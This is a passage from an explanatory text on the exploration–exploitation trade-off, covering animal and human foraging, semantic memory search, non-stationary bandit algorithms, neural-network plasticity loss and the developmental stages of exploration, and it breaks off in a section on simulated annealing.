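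One proposal is that foragers value rewards more when they come sooner. They can harvest a poor patch again at once, but can reach a fresh one only after a delay. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (2019) supports this account by comparing when rats leave patches with how they choose between earlier and later rewards. Other researchers have suggested that foragers dislike the risk of finding a poor patch, or are reluctant to leave a patch where they have already invested effort.

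The forager may also be unsure what the environment contains. *Overharvesting in human patch foraging reflects rational structure learning and adaptive planning* (2023) describes people who have to infer how many kinds of patch there are and give less weight to future rewards when they are less certain. By this account, staying longer than the supposedly best policy recommends is a reasonable response to incomplete knowledge, because that policy is best only for someone who fully knows the environment.

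In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* (2025), rats overstayed more with experience, whereas they should have overstayed less if ignorance were the main cause. The best stay was 89 seconds when travel between patches was short and 147 seconds when it was long. The rats' first visits were close to these times or shorter, but in some conditions later visits in the same session were nearly twice as long as the best stay. The rats may have become less hungry or more tired, so this result doesn't rule out a role for uncertainty at the start.

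Unsteady timing can also make it sensible to aim to leave later. In the berry example, suppose a forager leaves three minutes earlier than it intends half the time and three minutes later the other half. If it aims for 6 minutes, it averages 3.74 berries a minute. If it aims for 7.5, it averages 3.80, because a very short visit lowers the average more than a very long one. This justifies staying a quarter longer in the example, far less than the near doubling in some of the rats.

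Real foragers are certainly unsteady. Scholey and colleagues found that the same person or rat, in the same kind of patch, left at times that typically varied by 20% to 50% of the average stay. Their model gives the chance of leaving at each moment as

p(leave) = 1 / (1 + exp(c + Br)),

where r is the current reward, B is the weight the forager gives it, and c is a constant preference for staying or leaving. With c = −3 and B = 0.3, the chance of leaving in the next second is 0.2% when the patch yields 30 units a second, 50% when it yields 10, and 82% when it yields 5. The decision to leave thus depends on depletion but includes random exploration.

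The model explains why people's leaving times were no more variable in better patches, even though they stayed longer there. In the milk game, a patch that started at 57.5 units a second fell to 32.5 after 7.6 seconds, then declined exactly like a patch that had started at 32.5. Someone who seldom left before that point would have the same spread of leaving times in both patches, shifted 7.6 seconds later in the better one. The rats' reward fell in equal steps, and the model correctly predicted that the variability of their leaving times would change with the patch and the environment.

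Scholey and colleagues suggest that foragers overstay because they set B too high, so a small reward keeps them in the patch. The model fits the leaving times well, but because B is estimated from those times, a value that is too high mainly redescribes overstaying. The proposal would explain overstaying if researchers could predict a forager's B from something other than how long it stays.

Some apparent overstaying may not be a mistake. Calculations of the best length of stay usually count only food, while an animal may also be watching for predators, learning or saving energy, as *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* (2023) points out. In the second experiment of Cuthill and colleagues, three of the starlings spent 30% to 50% of their time on activities such as preening and singing. Limited time can also make staying the better choice, since a forager with 9 minutes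 left gains nothing by setting off for a bush 9 minutes away. *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints* (Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2025) reports that people adjust their foraging to time limits.

### Searching without visible edges

A berry bush has a clear edge, but a bumblebee in a meadow or a beetle hunting aphids may not be able to see where a patch begins or ends. Many animals then use area-restricted search, in which each find makes them search nearby for a while:

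1. The forager travels fairly straight until it finds food.
2. It slows down or turns more often, which keeps it close to the find.
3. Another find keeps it turning or makes it turn more.
4. If it finds nothing more, it gradually turns less, so its path straightens and carries it away.

In a review of search, Hills and colleagues describe a simple model in which a forager turns more often the more it has recently eaten. The forager needs no map and no estimate of the habitat's average food supply. It can move towards areas where food is densest because it turns most where it eats most, and so stays there longer.

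Clustered food makes this worthwhile. If 100 berries are scattered at random over a field of 10,000 squares, the chance of finding one in any square is about 1%, whether or not the forager has just found one next to it. If the berries instead lie in ten clumps of ten, each covering 25 squares, the chance before the first find is still 1% per square. After that find, 9 of the other 24 squares in the clump contain a berry, so the chance in each is 37.5%.

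The forager shouldn't leave at the first empty square, because even inside the clump, three empty squares in a row happen 22% of the time. Ten in a row happen only about once in 650 times, so by then the forager has almost certainly wandered out of the clump. If the berries were evenly spaced, the forager should move on as soon as it found one, because the next would be some distance away.

Area-restricted search therefore involves some learning, unlike the marginal value theorem. After a find, the forager can infer that it is probably in a patch. A run of empty squares may mean that it has used up the patch or left without noticing. The right response to a find also depends on how much patches vary. If every patch holds six items, each find leaves fewer to come. If some patches hold many and others almost none, a find suggests that the patch is rich, which is a reason to stay.

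People use similar cues in word puzzles. Andreas Wilke and colleagues asked people to make as many words as they could from sets of letters, with a 15-second delay whenever they switched to a new set. People were more likely to switch the longer their last word had taken and the longer they had gone without finding another. Animals from simple worms to mammals behave similarly, and dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, seems to help control this behaviour in many of them.

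### The dispute over Lévy walks

Area-restricted search works well after a find, but it gives little guidance before the first one, and it can keep a forager near a small patch when there is a much richer one far away. An occasional long move, made regardless of recent results, can help with both problems. In a Lévy walk, the forager makes many short moves and a few very long ones, and the probability of a move of length l is proportional to

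l^(−μ), with μ between 1 and 3.

If μ is 2 and the shortest move is 1 metre, half of all moves are longer than 2 metres, a tenth are longer than 10 and a hundredth are longer than 100. In a more ordinary random walk, longer moves become exponentially rarer. With the same shortest and median moves, only 0.2% would exceed 10 metres and practically none would exceed 100. When μ is close to 1, very long moves dominate and the path is almost straight. When μ is above 3, the walk spreads out over long distances much like an ordinary random walk.

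The physicist Gandhimohan Viswanathan and colleagues argued in 1999 that a Lévy walk with an exponent near 2 is best if food is scarce and the forager can't detect it from afar but can return to the same item later. If each item disappears once eaten, a nearly straight path is better because it avoids covering the same ground twice. The argument for Lévy walks assumes that the forager ignores what it has just found. When food is clustered, a forager can do better by using that information and staying near its finds.

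Viswanathan and colleagues reported Lévy walks in wandering albatrosses in 1996, but in 2007 Andrew Edwards and colleagues showed that the longest "flights" in those data were periods when the birds were probably sitting on their nests. Later researchers found evidence of Lévy-like movement in some albatrosses and other sea animals. Even when an animal's movements fit the Lévy formula well, researchers can't tell from the fit how the animal decides where to go, because a forager that makes short moves within patches and long moves between them can leave a similar record. Hills and colleagues call the conditions under which Lévy walks are common or optimal "hotly debated".

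### Naming animals

The same difficulty arises in research on memory, where the only record of a search is a list of words. Hills, Jones and Todd (2012), in *Optimal Foraging in Semantic Memory*, gave 141 students three minutes to type the names of as many animals as they could. The students averaged 37 names each and tended to name related animals together, such as several pets followed by several farm animals.

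To locate the patches, the researchers used 22 hand-made categories, including African animals, water animals and beasts of burden, and a computer model called BEAGLE, which had learned how similar words are from their use in Wikipedia. Both methods showed clusters. BEAGLE also gave evidence of depletion, since a word just before a switch had fewer similar words left to name than a word just after one.

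Hills and colleagues explained these clusters as the result of area-restricted search in memory. A person who has just said "hamster" uses it as a cue for similar animals. When the cue stops working well, she drops it and searches the whole category, where common animals such as "horse" come to mind most easily. "Horse" then becomes the next local cue.

The marginal value theorem predicts that people should leave a cluster when their rate of finding words there falls to their average for the whole three minutes. The students' timing fitted this prediction. The second word in a cluster came faster than average, and later words took longer and longer. The last word before a switch took no longer than average, but the first word of the next cluster took much longer than average. For 132 of the 141 students, the time for the last word did not differ reliably from their own average, and for the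 other nine it was shorter.

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists when each person makes only a limited number of switches. In the same study, students named about five fewer animals for each second by which the time for their last word in a cluster differed from their average time per word. Part of this relationship may be arithmetic. Someone who names 20 animals in three minutes averages 9 seconds per name, and someone who names 45 averages 4. If both miss the predicted time by 20%, the slower person is off by 1.8 seconds and the faster one by 0.8, although both follow the theorem equally closely.

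The evidence for deliberate changes of cue is mixed as well. A model that switched cues at the boundaries of the hand-made categories fitted 85 students better than one that always used both cues, though typically by a small margin. A version that placed switches where similarity dropped fitted 131 students better, but it had the advantage of using the finished list to decide where the switches were.

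### Could a random walk do the same?

*Random Walks on Semantic Networks Can Resemble Optimal Foraging* (Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths, 2015) produced similar patterns with a model that makes no decision to leave a patch. The model uses a network of words linked by word-association data, in which people say the first word that another word brings to mind. It moves at random along the links and names each animal the first time it reaches that animal's word.

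Suppose such a walk reaches a group of five farm animals, all linked to one another, and stays among them for a while. From the first animal, the next step always reaches a new one. Reaching the third then takes an average of 1.3 steps, the fourth 2 and the fifth 4, because the walk increasingly returns to animals it has already named. Once it has named all five, it must leave the group to find another, which may take longer still. The list therefore shows a cluster, a slowdown and a long pause at the switch, although the model never compares its current rate with an average.

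Jones, Hills and Todd replied that the network may already contain the search process that the walk seems to make unnecessary. Someone who hears "cat" and says "dog" has searched her memory for the answer, so a network built from millions of such answers reflects both how memory is organised and how people search it. BEAGLE's similarities come from written text, which reflects memory search less directly, though writers also have to retrieve their words.

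So the two sides disagree partly about what belongs to the map and what belongs to the search. A simple search on a detailed map can produce the same list as a more complex search on a simpler map, so success with one combination doesn't rule out the other. A direct comparison in *Comparing models of semantic fluency* (Avery and Jones, 2018) favoured the foraging account. Michael Jones is an author of the original study, the reply and this comparison, so a test by an independent group would be stronger evidence.

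Recent work has extended both approaches but has not settled the question. *Evidence for optimal semantic search throughout adulthood* (2023) applied the foraging account to adults of different ages, and *Optimally sequencing semantic search predicts creativity* (2026) connected efficient retrieval order with creative performance. An efficient order could come from good decisions about when to switch or from a memory whose links lead easily from one useful idea to the next. *Probabilistic modeling of the semantic fluency task with extended Markov networks* (2026) continued the network approach, treating each list as a chain of probabilistic steps between words.

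A better test would change the value of leaving without changing the current cluster, as Kacelnik did when he moved the starlings' feeder. For example, a researcher could let people press a button for a hint about a new group of animals, and vary how long the hint takes to arrive. If people compare their current rate with what they could get elsewhere, they should stay with the farm animals longer when hints are slow. A random walk on a fixed network would stay equally long however slow the hints were, unless the model also included a rule for when to ask for one.

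## What restarts exploration when conditions change

A searcher keeps learning about the option it is using, but it has to retry an abandoned option to find out whether that option has changed. A shop that settled on page B last spring will see clicks fall if visitors tire of B. If page A has become the better page instead, B's clicks stay the same and the shop doesn't notice.

In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) proved that the algorithms with the lowest regret in a stable environment are the most prone to missing a change in which arm is best. A standard upper confidence bound (UCB) rule tries a poor arm only about log(T) times in T choices. If it tries an arm 50 times in 10,000 choices, those trials are 200 choices apart on average, and the arm could become the best one for much of a gap without the algorithm detecting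 it.

Let R be an algorithm's regret if nothing changes, and R* its average regret if the worst arm becomes the best for one stretch at an unknown time. Apart from extreme cases,

R × R* ≥ C × T,

where C depends on the payoffs. If C is 1 and T is 10,000, an algorithm with a regret of 10 in the stable case has a regret of at least 1,000 in the changing one. The best it can guarantee for both is √T, or 100.

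### How often to check

A simplified example shows how much checking is worthwhile. A searcher has settled on one of two options, and each check of the other gives up Δ in reward. On each step, the other option has a probability p of improving, after which it yields G more reward per step than the chosen one. The improvement lasts, and one check reveals it.

If the searcher checks with probability q on each step, checking costs qΔ per step on average. An improvement goes unnoticed for about 1/q steps, so missed improvements cost about pG/q per step. The total, qΔ + pG/q, is lowest when

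q = √(pG/Δ).

With p = 0.001 and G = Δ, the best rate is about one check in 32 steps.

| Average steps between checks | Cost of checking, per step | Cost of missed improvements, per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100Δ | 0.010Δ | 0.110Δ |
| 32 | 0.031Δ | 0.032Δ | 0.063Δ |
| 100 | 0.010Δ | 0.100Δ | 0.110Δ |

Because of the square root, the searcher should check only twice as often if improvements become four times as common. Checking at regular intervals works better than checking at random, which sometimes leaves long gaps. With one check every 45 steps, the total loss is about 0.045Δ per step.

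Checking is worthwhile only if the searcher can use what it finds for long enough. After 32 steps without a check, the chance of an improvement is about 3%, so another check is expected to lose more than it gains unless some 30 steps remain. Short-lived improvements also make checking less worthwhile. If each lasts only 20 steps, a searcher that never checks loses 0.02Δ per step, less than it would lose with any schedule of random checks. Very rapid change can therefore make exploration less worthwhile, which is relevant to the prediction that unpredictability shortens early learning.

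### Forgetting old results

A searcher can also react too slowly when the option it is using gets worse. In a simulation by Garivier and Moulines, one arm always had a 50% chance of giving a reward. Another had a 40% chance for the first 3,000 choices, 90% for the next 2,000, and 40% for the last 5,000. Standard UCB found the improvement quickly because it had tried that arm so seldom that its uncertainty bonus was still large. After the arm got worse again, UCB took a very long time to return to the 50% arm. An arm with 2,000 results at 90% needs 8,000 more at 40% before its average falls to 50%, and only 5,000 choices remained.

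A constant learning rate solves this part of the problem. If each new result moves the estimate 10% of the way towards the latest reward, the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.5 after about 15 trials at the lower reward rate. But the searcher still learns nothing about options it doesn't choose.

Groß, Houston and colleagues (2008), in *Simple learning rules to cope with changing environments*, found that constant learning rates can make an agent stop exploring. They simulated an agent with two options whose chances of reward changed at random between 0 and 1. An agent with no information would get a reward on 50% of trials, and one that always knew the better option would get 64%. Under one rule, the agent always chose the option with the higher estimated reward. When each option changed once every 100 trials on average, this agent's performance peaked after about 200 trials, then fell towards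 that of an agent with no information.

This happens because the lower of the two estimates keeps dropping. The agent leaves an option when its estimate falls below the other's, and the abandoned option's estimate then stays frozen. The agent returns only after the new option's estimate has fallen even lower. With a learning rate of 10%, a single reward raises an estimate to at least 0.1, and each failure then cuts it by 10%. If the frozen estimate is 0.001, the agent switches only after at least 44 failures in a row. If it is 0.000001, the agent needs at least 110.

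Groß and colleagues also tested the rule used by the simulated bumblebees described earlier, which chooses options in proportion to their estimates. This rule escapes the ratchet only when the learning rate is small, as it was in the bumblebee simulation.

Their remedy is to let the estimate of an unchosen option recover a little on every trial, as if the option had just given a small part of a reward. With a recovery rate of 1%, an estimate of 0.2 passes 0.5 after 47 trials and 0.75 after 116. The agent therefore checks the other option sooner when its current option is doing badly. In the simulations, agents using this rule still performed well after a billion trials. Switching at random with a fixed probability worked less well because, according to Groß and colleagues, it ignores results.

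The decline may be fast enough to matter to an animal. Performance began to fall after a few hundred decisions, and Groß and colleagues point out that an animal that makes a decision every six seconds makes over 7,000 in twelve hours.

Garivier and Moulines analysed two versions of UCB that forget old results. Discounted UCB gives each result less weight as it ages, and sliding-window UCB uses only the results of the latest τ choices. Forgetting keeps the averages up to date and reduces the number of results that count for a neglected arm, so the arm's uncertainty bonus grows until the algorithm tries it again. In the simulation above, both versions returned to the better arm much sooner than standard UCB. They also followed an arm whose payoff rose and fell smoothly, which standard UCB failed to do.

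A short window forces the algorithm to relearn the poor arms often, while a long one leaves it relying on outdated results after each change. With U changes in T choices, the number of wrong choices is at most roughly

a × T log(τ)/τ + U × τ,

where a depends on the gap between the arms. The best window is proportional to √(T log(T)/U). If changes arrive at a steady rate r, the share of wrong choices is then of order √(r log(1/r)), nearly the same square root as in the checking example. To set the window this way, however, the designer must know in advance how often changes will occur.

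### Detecting a change and starting again

An algorithm can compare an option's recent results with its earlier ones and start exploring again when they differ by more than chance would explain, instead of forgetting old results continuously. It then goes from exploring to exploiting once in each stretch between changes.

The comparison requires fresh results from every option, including the poor ones. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) shows why an ordinary bandit algorithm doesn't supply them. A good detector needs only about log(T) results from an option, but the bandit algorithm may need a number of choices proportional to T to collect that many from a poor one. The paper therefore adds forced exploration, which takes a share of choices proportional to

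√(kA log(T)/T),

where A is the number of options and k rises with each detected change. With two options, 10,000 choices and a constant of 1, the share is 4.3% when k is 1 and 8.6% when k is 4.

*A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) proposes forcing exploration often after each restart, then gradually less often. This works without knowing the number of changes in advance, but a change that comes after a long stable period will take longer to detect.

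Some problems need no forced exploration to detect changes. If all the arms change at once, watching the arm being used is enough. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) studies a controller that keeps a system's output steady. When the controller is working perfectly, only unavoidable noise remains in the output, so any extra variation shows that the system has changed. The algorithm detects changes while exploiting and explores in a single block after each alarm.

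### Change and noise

A searcher can also become less certain about options it hasn't tried lately. Suppose an option's average payoff drifts at random by about 3 points per step, and the searcher's estimate of it has a standard error of 3. Each step without a trial adds 9 to the variance of the estimate, so after 15 steps the standard error is 12. A bonus for uncertainty then leads the searcher to try the option again, which is a form of directed exploration.

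Noisy rewards also make a searcher uncertain, but they make each trial less informative. Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, extended the Gittins index to options whose average rewards drift over time, and proved that the index's exploration bonus never falls when the drift gets faster and never rises when the rewards get noisier.

Noise in an option's results never helps a searcher. A searcher who sees clear results can add random noise to them and then follow any plan open to one who sees noisy results, so the first can never do worse. Drift, by contrast, raises the expected gain because it spreads out the values the option may turn out to have, and the searcher can leave if the value is low.

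Standard UCB and Thompson sampling explore more in both cases. Piray's formula reduces the bonus when rewards are noisy, and in simulations it matched or outperformed these and other methods.

The theorem is consistent with the earlier result about short-lived improvements. In Piray's model, drift has no tendency to reverse, so a good option is equally likely to get better or worse. If payoffs instead tend to return to an average, faster change can make a discovery lose its value sooner. The theorem also concerns the value of one option considered alone, not the best policy when unchosen options also drift.

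Piray predicts that people who mistake noise for change will explore too much when each trial is least informative, and that those who make the opposite mistake will explore too little. No experiment has tested this directly. *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty* comes close with a task in which the chances of reward for six options jump without warning, more often for the red options than for the blue. But the red options also have gains and losses twice as large, so their results vary more. A clean test would have to vary the frequency of jumps and the noise separately.

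### People in changing bandits

People seem to take uncertainty into account when payoffs drift, although the evidence depends on which models researchers compare. In 2006, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues gave people four options whose payoffs drifted slowly and found that softmax, which ignores uncertainty, described their choices best. Speekenbrink and Konstantinidis (2015), in *Uncertainty and Exploration in a Restless Bandit Problem*, found that a substantial number of participants chose according to the probability that each option was currently the best, as in Thompson sampling. As Ferguson and colleagues later noted, Daw's team hadn't tested this model, and a version of softmax still fitted some of the 2015 participants better.

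In *Humans Adopt Different Exploration Strategies Depending on the Environment* (2023), Ferguson, Fyshe and colleagues gave the same 30 people a drifting bandit with four options and a stable one with two. In the stable task, most people's choices fitted random exploration guided by value. In the drifting task, most fitted "win-stay, lose-shift", the policy Robbins analysed for two coins.

That policy responds when the current option gets worse, regardless of how long ago the person tried the others. It may still lead people to check the others often. If someone leaves whenever an option gives a smaller reward than last time, noise alone will make them leave frequently, and they will find improvements elsewhere without looking for them. The tasks also differed in the number of options, so drift may not be the only reason for the change in strategy.

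In a reversal task, two options swap payoffs without warning. *Human Belief State-Based Exploration and Exploitation* (Horvath, Colcombe and colleagues, 2021) uses a version that separates information from reward. On each of 160 trials, 24 adults chose between a square and a triangle. One shape had an 85% chance of winning a point and a 15% chance of losing one, and the other had the opposite odds. The shapes swapped odds every 17 to 23 trials. Participants saw the result only if they chose the shape on a particular side of the screen, and the shapes changed sides unpredictably.

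People chose the better shape 87% of the time when it was on the side that showed the result, but only 66% of the time when it was on the other side, even though picking the worse shape lost an average of 1.4 points. Some choices of the worse shape were mistakes, but mistakes alone can't explain why people chose the informative side on 61% of all trials. That side held the better shape exactly half the time, so someone interested only in points had no reason to favour it. A model that combined expected reward with expected information described 18 of the 24 people best.

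The participants were giving up reward for information, but they weren't checking an abandoned option. Because the shapes always swapped together, a result from either shape was equally informative about both. The same is true of the observe-or-bet task with changing lights. A drifting bandit with independent options is a better test of whether people go back to an option because they haven't tried it lately.

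### When a neural network can no longer learn

A bandit algorithm can always use a new result, because the result changes an option's average reward. Many reinforcement learning agents instead learn by adjusting the weights of a neural network. After long training, the network can lose plasticity, the ability to learn something new. The agent may then explore again and find a better way to act, but fail to adopt it.

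Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that standard deep networks trained on one task after another could eventually learn no better than shallow ones. They found the problem in both image recognition and reinforcement learning. A developer can't easily tell from an agent's rewards alone whether it failed to find a better strategy or found one but failed to learn from it. Training a fresh network on the same experience can help. If the fresh network learns the better strategy, the experience contained enough information.

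Researchers have proposed several causes for neural networks losing plasticity, the ability to keep learning, and one is dormant units. A common type of unit passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. If its input is negative for every example, its output is always zero, and the usual training method gives its incoming weights no signal to change. *FIRE* (2026) lists other warning signs, including very large weights and internal signals that become too similar to one another. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) explains that the training procedure can also be a cause, because it carries over a running record of past adjustments that favours earlier tasks.

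The remedies differ accordingly:

- **Resetting units or weights** restores some of the network's early flexibility. Dohare and colleagues continually replaced a small share of little-used units with new random ones. Other methods move all the weights part of the way back towards a fresh start.
- **Limiting the weights** during training keeps them close to their starting values or stops the internal signals from becoming too similar.
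- **Resetting the training procedure's record** removes its bias towards earlier tasks.
- **Changing the units** can prevent them from going dormant. *Sustaining Plasticity via Learnable Wavelet Activations in Continual Learning* (2026) pursues this approach with units whose response curves are themselves adjustable.

Resets can also erase useful knowledge. An agent that forgets its old strategy has to relearn it if the new one fails, so recent methods such as *FIRE* try to balance flexibility against stability.

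Loss of plasticity may be less serious outside the laboratory. Most experiments switch abruptly from one task to the next, but *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* finds that networks lose less plasticity when the task changes gradually. Developers can use this by blending old and new tasks during training, even if the real change is sudden. But an agent already at work can't always arrange such a transition, and a gradual change is harder for a change detector to spot.

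No single remedy for plasticity loss had become standard by 2026. Researchers were still investigating how to predict the loss from theory (*Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, 2026) and whether larger language models avoid it (*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, 2026).

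## Exploration and exploitation over a lifetime

A young animal has more reason to explore than an old one because it knows less and has more time left to use what it finds. Berger-Tal, Nathan and colleagues (2014), in *The Exploration-Exploitation Dilemma*, included both factors in a model of how much an individual should invest in learning at each stage of its life.

### A model with four phases

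The model follows an individual's energy E and its knowledge L. Knowledge brings in energy, with diminishing returns, and the individual decides how much energy, u, to spend on learning at each moment:

dE/dt = f × L/(k + L) − m − u

dL/dt = α × u − μ × L

Here f is the highest possible rate of energy gain, k is the knowledge needed to reach half that rate, m is the energy needed to stay alive, α is learning efficiency, and μ is the rate of forgetting. The individual starts with no knowledge and a small reserve of energy, which may never fall below a minimum. The best plan leaves the individual with the most energy at the end of its life. That final total stands for everything it used energy to produce during its life, such as offspring or wealth.

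Berger-Tal and colleagues solved the problem by computer for a wide range of values. The best plan always followed the same order, although some phases could drop out:

1. Establishment: the individual puts everything into learning and lives off its reserve.
2. Accumulation: the reserve has run out, so it gathers just enough energy to stay at the minimum and spends the rest on learning. The more it knows, the more it can spend.
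3. Maintenance: it learns only enough to replace what it forgets, and keeps the remaining energy.
4. Exploitation: it stops learning and uses what it knows until the end.

During maintenance, one more unit of knowledge would bring in just enough energy to pay for its own upkeep. This happens when

(k + L)² = αfk/μ.

Berger-Tal and colleagues illustrate an example in which f, k and α are all 1, μ is 0.08 and life lasts 20 units of time. The best level of knowledge is 2.54. At that level, a new unit of knowledge takes 1 unit of energy to acquire and brings in only 0.08 per unit of time, so the individual has to stop learning long before it dies. Solving the equations for this example and some variations gives the following lengths.

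| Case | Establishment | Accumulation | Maintenance | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life of 10 | 0.6 | 2.6 | none | 6.8 |
| Life of 20 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 10.9 |
| Life of 40 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 24.1 | 10.9 |
| Life of 20, forgetting 2.5 times as fast | 0.6 | 2.4 | 11.8 | 5.2 |
| Life of 20, learning twice as efficient | 0.8 | 2.1 | 7.0 | 10.1 |

A longer life lengthens accumulation only up to a point, after which all the extra time goes to maintenance. An efficient learner finishes accumulation sooner, and a very efficient one can skip it.

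Faster forgetting shortens the early period of accumulating knowledge, because there is less point in storing knowledge that won't last. Berger-Tal and colleagues use the same parameter for an environment that changes quickly, since change also makes old knowledge useless. Their model therefore predicts that individuals in an unpredictable environment spend less time on early learning but continue learning until later in life. In the example, an individual that forgets slowly stops learning at time 9, while one that forgets quickly stops at time 15 but never knows as much.

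The order of the phases follows from the assumptions. Learning comes first because the individual starts with no knowledge and can use what it learns early for the longest time. Knowledge then plateaus because of diminishing returns and forgetting. The final phase requires that the individual can foresee the end of its life. If the risk of death were the same at every age, the individual would have no reason to stop maintaining its knowledge. Berger-Tal and colleagues acknowledge that animals seldom know their lifespan, but argue that they can usually detect signs that the end is near.

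An animal that inherits reliable knowledge may skip the establishment phase, and a flood or a move to a new area can start the sequence again. The model also treats knowledge as a single quantity, so it can't represent an animal that settles on a poor feeding site because it never found a better one. This is the main risk of ending exploration too early in a bandit problem.

### Gannets that find their own fishing grounds

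Northern gannets are large seabirds that don't breed until they are at least four or five years old. Votier, Fayet and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of age and reproductive status on individual foraging site fidelity*, suggest that the birds use these years to explore the sea and then settle on the best places they have found. To test this, the researchers attached GPS loggers to gannets on Grassholm, an island off Wales, and compared each bird's successive feeding trips.

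The study measured how repeatable the furthest point of a bird's trips was. Repeatability is 1 if every bird always goes to its own place, and 0 if a bird's trips are no more alike than trips by different birds.

| | Breeders, 5 or older | Failed breeders, 5 or older | Immature birds, 2–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (trips) | 46 (152) | 5 (15) | 15 (70) |
| Repeatability, east–west | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
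| Repeatability, north–south | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average distance between routes of the same bird | 49 km | 55 km | 96 km |
| Average distance between routes of different birds | 74 km | 62 km | 107 km |

The breeders had favourite places and routes, while the immature birds went somewhere different each time. The failed breeders, which had lost their chick or egg that year, fell in between.

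Grecian, Lane and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the ontogeny of foraging behaviour*, found much the same difference at Bass Rock in Scotland, where they tracked 31 adults and 15 birds aged two to four. Adults were also more likely than immature birds to stop travelling and start feeding as a front (a boundary between bodies of water where plankton and fish gather) became stronger. This suggests that adults know more about where to find food. The routes alone show only that adults are more consistent. A young bird that wanted to return to a good place but couldn't find it again would also seem to be exploring.

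### Why age may not be the cause

The breeding gannets may have had no time to explore because they had a chick to feed. At Bass Rock, a typical adult trip lasted 24 hours and a typical immature trip 43, although the distances were similar. Failed breeders are a useful check because they have experience but no chick. Votier and colleagues note that most of the failed breeders in their study kept to the same sites, and conclude that experience matters more than the demands of breeding. But they had only five such birds, and the east–west repeatability of 0.42 has a confidence interval from 0 to 0.82. A failed breeder may also keep using a route it adopted while feeding a chick, so even if failed breeders kept closely to their routes, that wouldn't rule out breeding as the original cause.

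Both teams compared young gannets with different, older ones, and neither followed the same bird from age two to age five. The difference could therefore arise without any bird changing its behaviour, if consistent birds are more likely to survive. Suppose 20 of 100 young birds are faithful to one site and 60% of them live to breed, compared with 15% of the other 80. Twelve of each kind survive, so the faithful share rises from 20% to 50%. Grecian and colleagues mention that young birds that fail to learn to forage may die early, and call for studies that follow individuals over time.

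Deaths are common enough for this to matter in some seabirds. In *Navigating the unknown*, Morel, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) tracked 51 young lesser black-backed gulls, at least 29 of which died within six months. Before the gulls could fly, the researchers put each one in a small arena with a shelter and a red carpet and scored how readily it explored. The score didn't predict survival, but the sample was small, and the results are compatible with a risk of death anywhere from about 40% lower to 30% higher for each standard deviation increase in the score. Chicks with higher scores later spent more time in towns, but they didn't range more widely or revisit places less often. How readily a bird explores an arena may therefore have little to do with the kind of exploration that the gannet researchers measured.

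### Younger birds that explored less

The first flights of two tropical seabirds only partly fit the gannet pattern. In *First explorations*, Collet, Prudor and colleagues (2020) tracked red-footed boobies and great frigatebirds that had just learned to fly and were still returning to the colony. The young birds tended to set off in the same direction on successive trips, but less consistently than adults did, which fits the idea of early exploration followed by settling. However, they became no more consistent over their first weeks, so the study found a difference between ages but did not observe any bird settling. Wind affected the young birds' directions at first, especially in the light-winged frigatebirds, so some of their early variability may have come from being blown off course.

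In *Learning on the job?* (Morel, Allaert and colleagues, 2024), young gulls explored less than adults. The study compared 20 juvenile lesser black-backed gulls with 38 adults during the first 20 days of a stop on migration. The juveniles used smaller areas and travelled shorter distances than the adults, and returned to the same places about as much. The researchers had expected the juveniles to roam widely because they had never been there before. The adults started by covering a lot of ground, then flew less and spent more of their time feeding. The juveniles' areas also shrank, but their travel distances stayed much the same.

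Young gulls are poor fliers, so exploring may be too demanding for them. They also arrived later than the adults and could have followed them to food. The adults had probably visited the region before and may have been checking places they remembered. Experience can therefore make exploration less demanding and better aimed. The four-phase model leaves out this effect because it assumes that learning is equally demanding throughout life.

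The gull and gannet results also concern different timescales. An adult gull can go from exploring to exploiting in three weeks at every stop, even if it explores less overall than it did when young. A juvenile that hardly explores in its first three weeks could still explore a lot over the next three years.

### Childhood as a time to explore

Human children depend on adults for an unusually long time. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, Gopnik (2020) argues that this protected period evolved because it lets children explore widely, both in the world and among possible explanations of it, before they have to pursue practical goals. In terms of the four-phase model, parents who feed a child act like a large energy reserve, which lets the child stay in the first phase longer.

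Young orangutans show a similar pattern. *The ontogeny of exploratory object manipulation behaviour in wild orangutans* reports how often young animals examined and handled objects. The rate peaked at about two years and fell almost to zero by weaning, at around seven or eight. The decline coincides with the end of maternal support, as Gopnik's proposal would predict, but also with all the other changes that come with growing up.

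Children and adolescents tend to explore more than adults in experiments, according to *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development*, but the cause remains unclear. They may explore more because they know less or because they have longer to live, and these explanations are hard to separate because both factors change with age. Berger-Tal and colleagues note that older people put less effort into gaining knowledge through their social contacts, and so do young people with a terminal illness. This comparison could help separate the two explanations because ageing can't explain the reduced effort in the young people, though illness affects much more than how long a person expects to live.

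Researchers also disagree about whether younger children search more broadly. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* contrasts Gopnik's view that they do with work by Pelz and Kidd, who found that older children explored physical objects in more varied ways while younger ones repeated the same actions. A child may choose almost at random among squares on a screen and still repeat the same action with a toy.

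### Does development work like an optimisation algorithm?

Psychologists often compare growing up with simulated annealing, a method of searching for a good solution by making random changes. The algorithm always accepts a change that improves the solution. It accepts one that makes the solution worse by an amount d with probability

exp(−d/T),

where T is a "temperature" that falls over time. When T is 2, the algorithm accepts a loss of 1 about 61% of the time, and when T is 0.2, less than 1% of the time. Early on it can therefore leave a mediocre solution and look elsewhere, while later it makes only small improvements.

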